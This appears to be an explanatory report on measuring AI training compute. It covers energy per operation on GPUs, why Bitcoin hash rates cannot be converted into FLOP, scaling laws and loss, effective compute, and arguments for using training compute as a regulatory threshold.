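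An H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) per 16-bit operation. A GB200 uses about 0.48 pJ per 16-bit operation and 0.24 pJ per 8-bit operation. Some sources give the inverse. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists the H100 at 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt.

Real training uses more energy per useful operation because the chips keep drawing power while they wait for data. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100-hours. At the H100's rated power, that is:

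30.84 million hours × 700 watts = 21.6 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 7.8 × 10^13 joules

Dividing the training run's energy use by its 3.8 × 10^25 operations gives 2.0 pJ per operation. This is nearly three times the 0.7 pJ used at peak speed, as expected for a run with about 35% utilisation.

The 21.6 GWh is only a rough estimate of the run's electricity consumption. It assumes that the GPUs always drew their rated power, which is probably too high, and it leaves out the rest of the equipment, which makes it too low. The next table starts from the server measurement of 7.9 kilowatts, or about 990 watts per GPU, then adds 14% for network equipment and multiplies by a PUE of 1.1 for the building.

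| What the figure includes | Energy | Energy per useful operation |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs at rated power | 21.6 GWh | 2.0 pJ |
| Servers at the measured draw | 30 GWh | 2.9 pJ |
| Whole facility | 38 GWh | 3.6 pJ |

The last two rows are rough estimates, because Meta's servers may have drawn more or less power than the one in the experiment. But the energy figure for the same training run can clearly vary by almost a factor of two depending on what it includes, so anyone reporting one needs to specify this.

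The Swiss model Apertus 70B has a published energy figure, which its developers calculated rather than measured. They trained the model on GH200 modules, each of which combines a GPU of the H100's generation with an ordinary processor. *Apertus* gives about 5 GWh for training, assuming 560 watts per module, 4,096 modules and 90 days. Dividing this by the 6.74 × 10^24 operations used gives 2.7 pJ per operation.

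The developers also report that the main run used about 6 million GPU-hours. At 560 watts, that is 3.4 GWh, or 1.8 pJ per operation. The published figure of 5 GWh is higher because it is based on 4,096 modules running for 90 days, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. The 90 days is the developers' estimate of a realistic training time with overheads, while the 6 million hours leaves out failures, downtime and the time to load the model. The actual consumption was probably above 3.4 GWh, but the 5 GWh is an estimate rather than a meter reading.

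*Apertus 1.5* also assumes 560 watts per GPU. It reports roughly 2 million GPU-hours and 1.1 GWh for the logged parts of the additional training, excluding post-training, evaluation and time when reserved chips were idle. Because it assumes the same wattage, its energy figure doesn't confirm the earlier one.

Energy per operation also depends on what the chip is doing. *TokenJoule* (2026), a paper on modelling the energy use of language models, lists these values for an A100 working with 16-bit numbers:

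| Activity | Energy |
|---|---|
| One operation in the matrix circuits | 0.70 pJ |
| One operation in the general-purpose circuits | 12.97 pJ |
| Moving one byte from main memory | 104.88 pJ |

The 0.70 pJ figure covers only the arithmetic and matches the H100's by chance. Dividing the A100's full rated power by its peak speed gives 1.3 pJ.

A training run's energy figure doesn't apply to inference because of the energy needed to move data. When an A100 generates a token for a single user, it fetches each two-byte parameter from memory, which takes about 210 pJ, and then performs two operations with it, which take 1.4 pJ. Moving the data therefore takes about 150 times as much energy as the arithmetic. Serving more users at once lowers the energy per operation and raises the chip's total output, because each fetched parameter is used in more operations.

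### How quickly a conversion becomes outdated

Pilz and colleagues found that the energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers improved by a factor of 1.34 a year between 2019 and 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 1.43. They divided peak 16-bit speed by facility power, so the figure includes cooling but not changes in utilisation. Most of the improvement came from new chips. Better PUE contributed less than 5% a year, and it can't improve much further because it is already close to its minimum of 1.

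Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives a slightly faster rate for AI hardware, roughly 40% a year. The two rates are compatible, since 40% is within the interval for supercomputers and supercomputers don't always use the most efficient chips available.

Suppose someone calculates the H100e per megawatt of a new site and then applies that ratio to sites built later. The estimate will be too low by these factors:

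| Years later | At 1.34 a year | At 1.40 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

On either trend, the error reaches 10% in about four months. In practice, the ratio jumps when operators install a new generation of chips. A ratio based on H100s was still roughly right for new Nvidia sites in early 2024, but it would understate the computing power of a GB200 site by a factor of 1.8.

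An existing site keeps the same ratio of watts to H100e until its owner adds or replaces chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data centre in Nebraska has 199,000 H100e on 237 megawatts of IT power, or about 1,190 watts per H100e. It projects 904,000 H100e on 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028, or 437 watts each. Applying the present ratio to 395 megawatts would give 332,000 H100e, a little over a third of the projection. The projection could easily be wrong, since it depends on which chips Google installs, but the present ratio would almost certainly be a worse guide.

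Power also understates the growth in computing capacity at the largest sites. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single data centre's power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, a factor of 2.3 a year. If efficiency also improves by 34–40% a year, the computing capacity of record sites grows by a factor of about 3 a year.

Figures for energy per operation become outdated in the same way. At 60–80% of capacity, Aiken would use about 65 GWh in 30 days. At the 2.9 pJ per operation calculated for Llama's servers, that much energy is enough for 8 × 10^25 FLOP, but the estimate based on Aiken's chips was 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Most of the gap comes from newer chips and the switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic.

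### Estimating training compute from power readings

A developer's account of a training run may be incomplete or false, so outside inspectors would benefit from a way to estimate the number of operations it used without seeing the code. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher tested whether power readings were enough for this, using a workstation with two linked Nvidia V100s, a chip from 2017.

The researcher wrote a program that trained small transformers on random tokens and ran it with 91 combinations of model size, text length and batch size. Both GPUs were busy at least 80% of the time in 88 of these, and the researcher ran each of those ten times. PyTorch's FlopCounterMode provided the true number of operations. A monitoring program recorded the GPUs' power twice a second, along with their memory activity and the traffic between them.

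The simplest estimator used only power:

operations = (energy used − idle energy − fixed overhead × time) ÷ energy per operation

The researcher calculated the overhead and the energy per operation from two-thirds of the workloads, tested the formula on the remaining third, and repeated this with 200 random splits.

| Estimator | Median error |
|---|---|
| Linear formula with power, memory activity and traffic | 15.1% |
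| Linear formula with power only | 12.9% |
| Small neural network with all three signals and running time | 10.4% |

Surprisingly, the linear formula was more accurate without the extra signals. This is probably because all the workloads consisted mostly of matrix multiplication on busy chips, so energy already tracked the number of operations closely. The extra signals then gave the formula more ways to fit peculiarities of the calibration workloads. The neural network could combine the signals in more complicated ways, but it reduced the error by only 2.5 percentage points.

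An error of 10–13% would be excellent for an estimate of a secret training run. Erben, Negele and colleagues found that two standard methods gave estimates of the same run that differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. But the experiment was easier than estimating a secret run, because the researcher could calibrate the formula on the same two chips, using workloads whose exact number of operations was known. An inspector would need similar access to the developer's hardware and would have to recalibrate for each type of chip and numerical precision.

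The experiment used two V100s, so it also missed much of what happens in a large cluster, where thousands of chips exchange data through network switches, some fail, and many wait for others to finish. The workloads all used 16-bit numbers, while many leading developers now train with 8-bit numbers. The power readings came from sensors on the GPUs, so the experiment doesn't show that a meter on a server or a building would work as well. With all three signals in the linear formula, many workloads had errors above 20%, which the median error doesn't show.

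Accuracy fell when the researcher tried to evade the estimator. For now, the method is more promising as a check on a developer's reported figure than as a replacement for it.

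## Why Bitcoin's hash rate cannot be turned into AI compute

Bitcoin mining machines can't run AI because they do no floating-point arithmetic. People sometimes ask how much AI the Bitcoin network could run, because miners use gigawatts of electricity and report their computing power in very large numbers. Hashes have no valid conversion to FLOP, but people have used a conversion factor from 2011 anyway. Applied to current figures, it makes the network seem equivalent to 13 billion H100s, roughly a thousand times as many as its electricity could power.

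### What mining machines compute

Bitcoin records payments in batches called blocks. Miners compete to add the next block, and the winner receives new bitcoins and transaction fees. Each miner prepares an 80-byte header that includes short fingerprints of the new payments and of the previous block. The miner's machine runs the header through a scrambling function called SHA-256, then runs the result through it again to get a 256-bit number that is effectively random. If the number is below the network's current target, the miner wins. Otherwise, the machine changes a few bits of the header and tries again. Bitcoin Wiki's *Hash per second* counts each attempt, including both passes, as one hash.

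SHA-256 works on 32-bit whole numbers. Under NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), the US government standard that defines it, the function splits its input into chunks of 512 bits and mixes each chunk into eight running values over 64 rounds. Counting every operation in the formulas gives these totals:

| Operation | Number per chunk |
|---|---|
| 32-bit additions | 600 |
| Rotations and shifts | 672 |
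| Logical operations (AND, XOR, NOT) | 1,024 |
| Floating-point operations | 0 |

The additions discard anything beyond 32 bits. Rotations and shifts move a number's bits sideways, and logical operations work on each bit separately.

Each attempt processes three chunks, two for the header and one for the second pass. The first chunk can stay the same for billions of attempts, so miners can reuse its result, which leaves about 4,600 operations per attempt. Multiplying a hash rate by 4,600 gives integer operations per second, not FLOP/s.

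A GPU can both run neural networks and compute SHA-256 hashes, but it uses different circuits for each. The H100's peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s comes from its matrix circuits, which are no use for SHA-256, so that peak doesn't predict how fast the chip can hash. Neural networks also tolerate rounding, whereas one wrong bit in SHA-256 changes the whole result.

Bitcoin's hash function needs very little hardware. Shirriff ran it on a 15-bit spacecraft computer from the 1960s, which took 10.3 seconds per hash (*Bitcoin mining on an Apollo Guidance Computer*). Shirriff had earlier computed it by hand at a rate of 0.67 hashes per day.

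### Estimating the network's hash rate

Nobody can measure the network's hash rate directly, because miners don't report every attempt. Observers infer it from how often miners find blocks and from the difficulty, a measure of how rare a winning hash is. At difficulty 1, a miner needs about 2^32 (4.3 billion) attempts on average to find a block. At difficulty D, it needs D times as many:

hash rate = difficulty × 2^32 ÷ average seconds per block

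BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) gives figures for 14–27 November 2026. The difficulty was 134.82 trillion, and miners found a block every 9 minutes 18 seconds, or 558 seconds:

(1.3482 × 10^14) × 2^32 ÷ 558 = 1.038 × 10^21 hashes per second

This is 1,038 exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is 10^18 hashes.

Many sources divide by 600 seconds instead, because Bitcoin's software aims for one block every ten minutes. With the same difficulty, that gives only 965 EH/s. The software adjusts the difficulty every 2,016 blocks to bring the average back to ten minutes, and on 27 November it raised the difficulty to 145.09 trillion. Dividing by 600 with the new difficulty gives 1,039 EH/s, almost exactly the rate for the previous two weeks. The 600-second formula describes the period before an adjustment, as Bitcoin Wiki's *Difficulty* explains, but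 it is easy to apply it to the wrong two weeks.

Luck distorts hash rate estimates based on short periods. In *What is the Bitcoin Network's Real Hashrate?*, Lopp compared estimates made at the same moment, when the real rate was around 350 EH/s. The latest block alone gave 4,470 EH/s, because the miner happened to find it very quickly, while the last 1,000 blocks gave 342 EH/s. The typical random error is about one divided by the square root of the number of blocks, or 8% for a day's 144 blocks and 2% for 2,016 blocks.

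*What Is Hashrate?* (2026), by ViaBTC, a company that coordinates miners, gives the network's hash rate as about 860 EH/s on 26 August 2026. If that figure covers a single day, luck alone could easily have moved it by 70 EH/s.

### The 2013 comparison with supercomputers

In May 2013, several news sites reported that the Bitcoin network was faster than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined. Siluk (2013), in *Bitcoin network out-muscles top 500 supercomputers*, put the network's speed at 1,039.79 petaflop/s, more than eight times the supercomputers' total. The comparison came from The Genesis Block, a Bitcoin news site.

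That speed was calculated rather than measured, by multiplying the network's hash rate, about 82 trillion hashes per second, by 12,700 FLOP per hash. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Bitcoin network speed 8 times faster than top 500 supercomputers combined* (2013), the 12,700 was an opportunity cost, meaning the floating-point work that miners' graphics cards could have done instead.

Suppose a graphics card can do either 200 million hashes or 2.54 trillion FLOP in a second. Each hash then takes as long as 12,700 FLOP. If all the miners had used such cards, multiplying their total hash rate by 12,700 would have given roughly the speed at which the cards could do other calculations if mining stopped, although it would not have described the mining itself.

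Even then, the ratio depended on the card. AMD's cards were much better at hashing than Nvidia's, so their owners gave up fewer FLOP per hash. The Apollo computer could do about 40,000 additions per second, and could have done about 412,000 additions in the time it would have needed for one hash.

Miners soon stopped using graphics cards. The first chips designed only for Bitcoin mining appeared in 2012, according to the Cambridge Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index. *The Unreasonable Fundamental Incertitudes Behind Bitcoin Mining* (2013) puts the general switch to these chips in mid-2013. The chips have fixed circuits for SHA-256 and can't do anything else. Switching one off frees no floating-point capacity, so its owner gives up zero FLOP per hash.

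Siluk noted that the 12,700 figure dated from 2011, before mining chips became common, and called the comparison very rough. Gizmodo's *The World's Most Powerful Computer Network Is Being Wasted on Bitcoin* suggested that one exaflop/s was "probably a little low" because it left out mining chips. That is almost certainly wrong, because an estimate based on difficulty includes every machine that helps to find blocks. The total already counted mining chips, using the graphics card figure of 12,700 FLOP per hash.

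The factor of eight was also doubtful. Siluk mentioned a reader who had calculated six. The original comparison named Sequoia as the fastest supercomputer, but Titan had overtaken it in November 2012, so an outdated list probably explains the difference.

insideHPC's *Bitcoin Network Aggregates More Cycles than the TOP500* (2013) included the same conversion in reverse. If supercomputers got one hash for every 12,700 FLOP, the top 500 together would have had 12% of the network's hash rate. This doesn't support the original claim, because it is the same ratio turned upside down. It also assumes that supercomputers hash as efficiently as graphics cards, relative to their floating-point speed.

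### Testing the conversion on current figures

Applying the old factor to the hash rate from November 2026 gives:

(1.038 × 10^21) × 12,700 = 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP/s

Dividing by the H100's 16-bit peak gives 13.3 billion H100s, and dividing by its 8-bit peak gives 6.7 billion. Both are hundreds of times the world's stock of AI chips, which was very roughly 30 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026.

The result for a single machine is just as absurd. A mining machine with a hash rate of 200 trillion hashes per second would run at 2.54 exaflop/s, faster than the 2.2 exaflop/s of LineShine, the top supercomputer on the TOP500 list. The machine also has more than twice the hash rate of the entire Bitcoin network in May 2013.

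Electricity gives a more realistic comparison. Makers state the efficiency of mining machines in joules per terahash (J/TH), where a terahash is a trillion hashes. Multiplying this by the hash rate in terahashes per second gives the power in watts. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) lists about 17.5 J/TH for the Antminer S21, a recent machine, and 29.5 for the older S19. The table assumes that the whole network uses one model or the other, with 10% added for cooling and other overhead, as in the Cambridge index's central estimate.

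| | All S21s | All S19s |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the machines | 18.2 GW | 30.6 GW |
| Power with overhead | 20.0 GW | 33.7 GW |
| H100s that this power could run | 9.8 million | 16.6 million |
| H100-equivalents if the chips were GB200s | 17.3 million | 29.1 million |

The last two rows use the earlier figures of 2,035 watts of facility power per H100 and 1,157 watts per H100-equivalent for GB200s. Even the highest total is less than 0.25% of 13.3 billion. Running 13.3 billion H100s would take about 27 terawatts, several times the output of all the world's power stations.

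The real mix of machines is probably closer to the S21 column. ViaBTC cites a Cambridge estimate of 16.09 gigawatts for 1 August 2026, when the hash rate was around 868 EH/s. Without the 10% overhead, this comes to about 17 J/TH. Cambridge also multiplies the hash rate by the efficiency of known machines, so the match isn't independent confirmation. Cambridge has no meter readings and assumes miners run only machines that are profitable at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

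The conversion fails so badly because mining chips have improved so much at hashing. At 17.5 J/TH and 12,700 FLOP per hash, a mining machine would use 0.0014 picojoules per FLOP. An H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules at its 16-bit peak, 500 times as much. The mining figure is so low because the machines do a different, much simpler calculation and their designers removed everything it doesn't need, not because AI hardware has improved that much.

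### What miners can reuse for AI

AI developers do want mining companies' land and large grid connections, which can take years to get. ChinaTechNews.com's *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) reports that Hut 8, Core Scientific and TeraWulf have all signed AI data centre deals worth billions of dollars, including $26.6 billion in contracts for Hut 8.

The buildings are harder to reuse. A mining machine that computes 200 trillion hashes per second at 17.5 joules per trillion hashes draws about 3.5 kilowatts, and fans can often cool it. One of Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 systems draws about 140 kilowatts, as much as 40 of those machines, and needs liquid cooling. Some air-cooled buildings can take less dense AI servers, but the owner may still have to change the cooling and power distribution.

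Mining also needs little networking and can tolerate power interruptions. Each attempt is independent, so the machines hardly need to communicate, while AI chips in a large training run constantly exchange results. Miners can switch off when electricity is expensive and lose only the income from that time. A company that serves AI users can't shut down as easily, so it usually needs backup power.

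In November 2025, IREN, which began as a Bitcoin mining company, announced a contract to supply Microsoft with GB300 capacity at its 750-megawatt campus in Childress, Texas. The campus already had mining buildings and a grid connection, but IREN planned to build new liquid-cooled data centres for the GPUs, with 200 megawatts of IT power. At the earlier figure of 2.2 kilowatts per GB300, that is enough for about 90,000 chips, or 230,000 H100-equivalents.

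Cooling also takes a larger share of the electricity at an AI site. A 100-megawatt connection can supply 91 megawatts of mining machines with 10% overhead, but only 71 megawatts of AI equipment with 40% overhead (a PUE of 1.4).

A miner's hash rate can still help estimate its AI potential, but only through the amount of electricity it implies. MARA, another mining company, reported 70.3 EH/s for the second quarter of 2026, according to ViaBTC. If its machines averaged 17.5 J/TH, they needed 1.23 gigawatts, or 1.35 with overhead. That much power could run about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in new data centres with GB200s. MARA could host at most this many, and only after replacing all its machines, rebuilding its sites, and either buying the chips or finding a customer to supply them.

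A fall in the network's hash rate is weak evidence that AI is taking over miners' electricity. ChinaTechNews.com reports that the hash rate fell from more than 1,000 EH/s in late 2025 to about 868 EH/s in late July 2026. At 17.5 J/TH, the machines behind the lost 132 EH/s would draw 2.3 gigawatts. But miners also shut down machines that had become unprofitable, and by November the network was back at 1,038 EH/s. Contracts and construction at individual sites are much better evidence of how much power has moved to AI.

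## Judging a model's capability from its training compute

A model's total training compute in FLOP has some connection with what the model can do, unlike a hash rate. Among models of the same period whose developers use similar methods, one with ten times the training compute is usually better overall. The total is also good evidence of what the training run cost. But it is weak evidence that a model has any particular skill, and ranking models from different years or companies by training compute can put them in the wrong order.

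### Scaling laws

When a language model trains on text, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures how good these predictions are. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over all positions in the text. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0, and a model with a loss of 2.0 typically gives the right token a probability of about 13.5%.

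Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls as a power of training compute, provided that the developer increases the model's size and its training data together:

new loss = old loss × (old compute ÷ new compute)^0.05

Suppose a model reaches a loss of 2.00 with 10^24 FLOP, and its developer wants to know what 10^26 FLOP would achieve:

2.00 × (10^24 ÷ 10^26)^0.05 = 2.00 × 0.794 = 1.59

A hundred times the compute reduces the loss by about a fifth and raises the typical probability of the right token to 20%. Halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times the compute.

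A FLOP total doesn't show how the developer divided the compute between model size and training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 39 tokens per parameter and the 8-billion-parameter version on nearly 1,900. A larger model trained on less text would have reached a lower loss than the small Llama for the same FLOP, but would have cost more to run.

Developers use scaling laws to plan larger models. They train several small ones, fit a curve to the losses and extend it to the size they can afford. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from text.

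The curve can't fall forever, because no model can predict text perfectly. If the lowest possible loss in the example were 1.5, the prediction of 1.59 would be close to it, and the real curve would probably flatten out earlier. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that nobody knows what the lowest possible loss is. Pachocki expects small reductions in loss near that limit to bring larger gains in intelligence than the same reductions do now.

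### Why a lower loss is not a particular skill

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most tokens have nothing to do with any given skill, so a model could get much better at chemistry while its loss hardly changed.

Skills can also appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves the problem 0.5% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 99%, 61%. Someone who tested only the weakest of these models would probably conclude that it lacked the skill.

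OpenAI's experience is similar. The company publishes its models' losses as "log-perplexity", another name for the same quantity. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could usefully reason in steps. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects further major abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

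We can infer very little about compute from these loss figures, because the 2020 exponent came from general web text and OpenAI measures loss on its own internal code. Applying that exponent anyway, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times as much compute.

Losses from different companies are even harder to compare, because each company tests on its own data and splits text into tokens differently. A model that reads longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions. Microsoft avoided both problems by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data with OpenAI's way of splitting text, and got a loss of 0.819. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft said other companies might have to report loss per byte of text instead of per token.

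The largest gap between loss and capability comes from reinforcement learning, which usually follows pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The Chinese technology news site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
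|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below both o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

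The scores come from Anthropic's internal index, and Kaplan was arguing against OpenAI's proposal to limit development based on loss. Still, the losses for the OpenAI models come from OpenAI, and Pachocki himself writes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases capability without reducing loss.

### Effective compute

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. Effective compute adjusts for this so that people can compare runs from different years. If algorithms improve by a factor g each year, a run that takes place t years after a reference date is worth:

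effective compute = FLOP × g^t

For a run of 10^26 FLOP, this gives:

| Years after the reference date | Effective compute at 3× a year | Effective compute at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^28 |

The same formula gives the rate at which the compute needed for a given result falls. After two years, matching the original run would take 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 3× a year and 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP at 6×. The requirement falls to a tenth of its original level in about 25 months at the lower rate and 15 months at the higher one.

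Developers have also increased raw training compute about fourfold a year since 2010, according to Heim and Koessler. At the lower rate of algorithmic progress, effective compute would therefore grow 12-fold a year, and at the higher rate, 24-fold.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given loss had been halving about every eight months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.8 to 5.3, so 3× is close to the central estimate and 6× is slightly above the range. For 2026, Vladimir Nesov guesses in a comment on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that new pretraining methods multiplied effective compute by about 3. Heim and Koessler cite much larger gains from improvements after pretraining, worth up to 5 to 20 times the training compute, but these come from particular techniques, so they can't simply be used as yearly rates.

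Estimates of algorithmic progress differ partly because researchers hold different things constant. A study of the compute needed to reach a fixed loss would show no progress between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, while one based on benchmark scores would show a good deal. Some of that progress came from extra compute for reinforcement learning rather than better algorithms. Researchers also have to decide whether to count better training data as an algorithmic improvement. In addition, some improvements save a larger share of the compute in large runs than in small ones.

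Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index began growing about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers began to put more effort into reinforcement learning. An estimate of g based on older models could therefore be too low for recent ones. But the index doesn't separate algorithms from compute, so the 90% figure can't be applied directly to g.

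Errors in the compute figures may matter most. If a new model matches one from two years earlier and seems to have used a ninth of the compute, then the compute needed for that capability fell each year by a factor, g, of √9, or 3. If the new model actually used a quarter of what outsiders estimated, the ratio is 36 and g is 6. Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of ten in many of its estimates for individual models, so comparing two models can't distinguish 3× from 6× unless their developers publish accurate compute data.

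Treating g as constant is also an assumption. Pachocki thinks that AI systems could produce an "avalanche" of pretraining advances as early as 2027. He attributes OpenAI's rapid progress in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. Outsiders have little evidence to check such claims against. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

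### What a training total can miss

A developer can count the operations used in reinforcement learning, but scaling laws for pretraining don't predict how much those operations improve the model. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended leaving out all compute used after pretraining, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of. That advice is now out of date, and in 2025 Heim co-wrote a study with Erben, Negele and another colleague for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that recommended a broader count. It would include all computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, unless there is a clear reason to exclude it.

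Developers also train models on synthetic data, text that another model has written. Suppose a model with 1 trillion active parameters writes 1 trillion tokens, which takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP at 2 operations per parameter per token. A smaller model with 100 billion parameters then trains on those tokens and 9 trillion others, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting only the smaller model's training would understate the combined total by a quarter.

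Even the combined total omits the compute used to train the larger model. This is a bigger problem with distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. If the large model took 10^26 FLOP to train, the small one benefits from that compute, though its own total is much lower. Adding the full 10^26 FLOP to the small model's total would also be misleading, since developers can use one large model to train dozens of small ones.

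Something like this may have happened with Claude 3.5. Anthropic announced a large version, Opus, but released only smaller ones. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relays a report by SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished training Opus and used it to write synthetic data and judge answers for the mid-sized Sonnet. Anthropic had a commercial reason to do this, because the previous Opus cost customers $75 per million output tokens and Sonnet cost $15. If this secondhand report is right, counting only Sonnet's own training FLOP would make it look more efficient than it was.

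Lower precision makes training compute totals from different periods less comparable. A switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can double the FLOP total for the same chips and running time. The model's loss would not fall as far as the scaling law predicts for twice the compute, because rounding to shorter numbers discards information and offsets some of the gain.

A training total also excludes inference, and a model's capability depends increasingly on how much compute it uses to answer. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they give an answer. For a model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters, the difference is large:

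| Output | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Short direct answer | 500 | 3.7 × 10^13 |
| Long reasoning | 50,000 | 3.7 × 10^15 |

These figures leave out attention, which would add more operations to the longer answer than to the shorter one. The longer answer takes at least a hundred times as many operations, although the training compute is the same for both. A billion of the longer answers would use 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3's pretraining run. Anyone who compares capability with training compute should therefore also report how many tokens the model could use in the test and how many attempts it had.

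### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that summer. GPT-5 was more capable but probably took less training compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. OpenAI hasn't published total training compute for either model, and GPT-5's reinforcement learning would narrow the gap by an unknown amount.

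Each earlier GPT model had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that such a run would take at least 200,000 of them. The 200,000 figure is low, because that many H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak would need 146 days, and finishing in 100 days would take about 293,000. OpenAI also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments.

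The company could also improve its models with less compute. The table of losses shows how much reinforcement learning had added to models with GPT-4o's level of pretraining. Another round of reinforcement learning was a better use of scarce chips than a huge pretraining run, especially after GPT-4.5 had disappointed many people.

This doesn't mean that pretraining had stopped working. thezvi notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, but has fallen quickly since GPT-5.3. Some of the flat period could be an artefact, since OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o, and its test set is fairly small. The later improvement is harder to dismiss as an artefact, because Pachocki describes major new abilities that arrived with it.

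### McCandlish's statement on Claude

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that these included some frontier models, and that some used considerably less. McCandlish, second author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, said that people outside Anthropic had generally overestimated its training compute. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

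He gave no totals for individual models and no accounting method. backslashN writes that McCandlish later clarified on social media that the figure includes reinforcement learning. It is still unclear whether it includes synthetic data, a share of any larger model used for distillation, or abandoned runs. The word "most" also allows for exceptions, and Nesov points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

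No outsider has verified the statement, and Anthropic benefits from looking more efficient than its competitors. But McCandlish used it to argue for a lower legal threshold, which he expects to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. That makes the statement more credible, because the company would gain little by inventing a reason to regulate more of its own models.

The statement shows how far off an informed outsider's estimate can be. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations on 8-bit numbers, using the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. He now thinks 16-bit numbers and the equivalent of 25,000 H100s are more likely. Each change halves the estimate, so his new estimate is about 7.5 × 10^25. This is also a guess, but it fits McCandlish's limit.

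Effective compute helps explain how a smaller training run can produce a better model. The earlier rough estimate for Grok 3, released in February 2025, was 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose Anthropic trained a Claude model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP a year and a half later. If training efficiency improved 3× a year, that run would be equivalent to 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP in early 2025, or 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP at 6× a year. At either rate, Claude would have more effective compute than Grok 3 despite using just over a quarter of the raw compute. The adjustment assumes that the two companies were equally efficient in 2025, which nobody outside them can check.

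### The dispute over compute as a proxy

The main argument for using training compute in regulation is practical. A developer can estimate it before training starts, while a capability test needs a finished model. It is easy to calculate, and a cloud provider could help check it without seeing the model or its data. Training with more compute also costs more, so rules based on compute fall mostly on companies that can afford to comply. Heim and Koessler add that such a measure is hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods will generally get a weaker model.

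They want regulators to use training compute as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely, and then to use evaluations to decide what safeguards a model needs. They don't claim that compute measures danger accurately. The Joint Research Centre study takes a similar view and says that other metrics do worse on these practical requirements.

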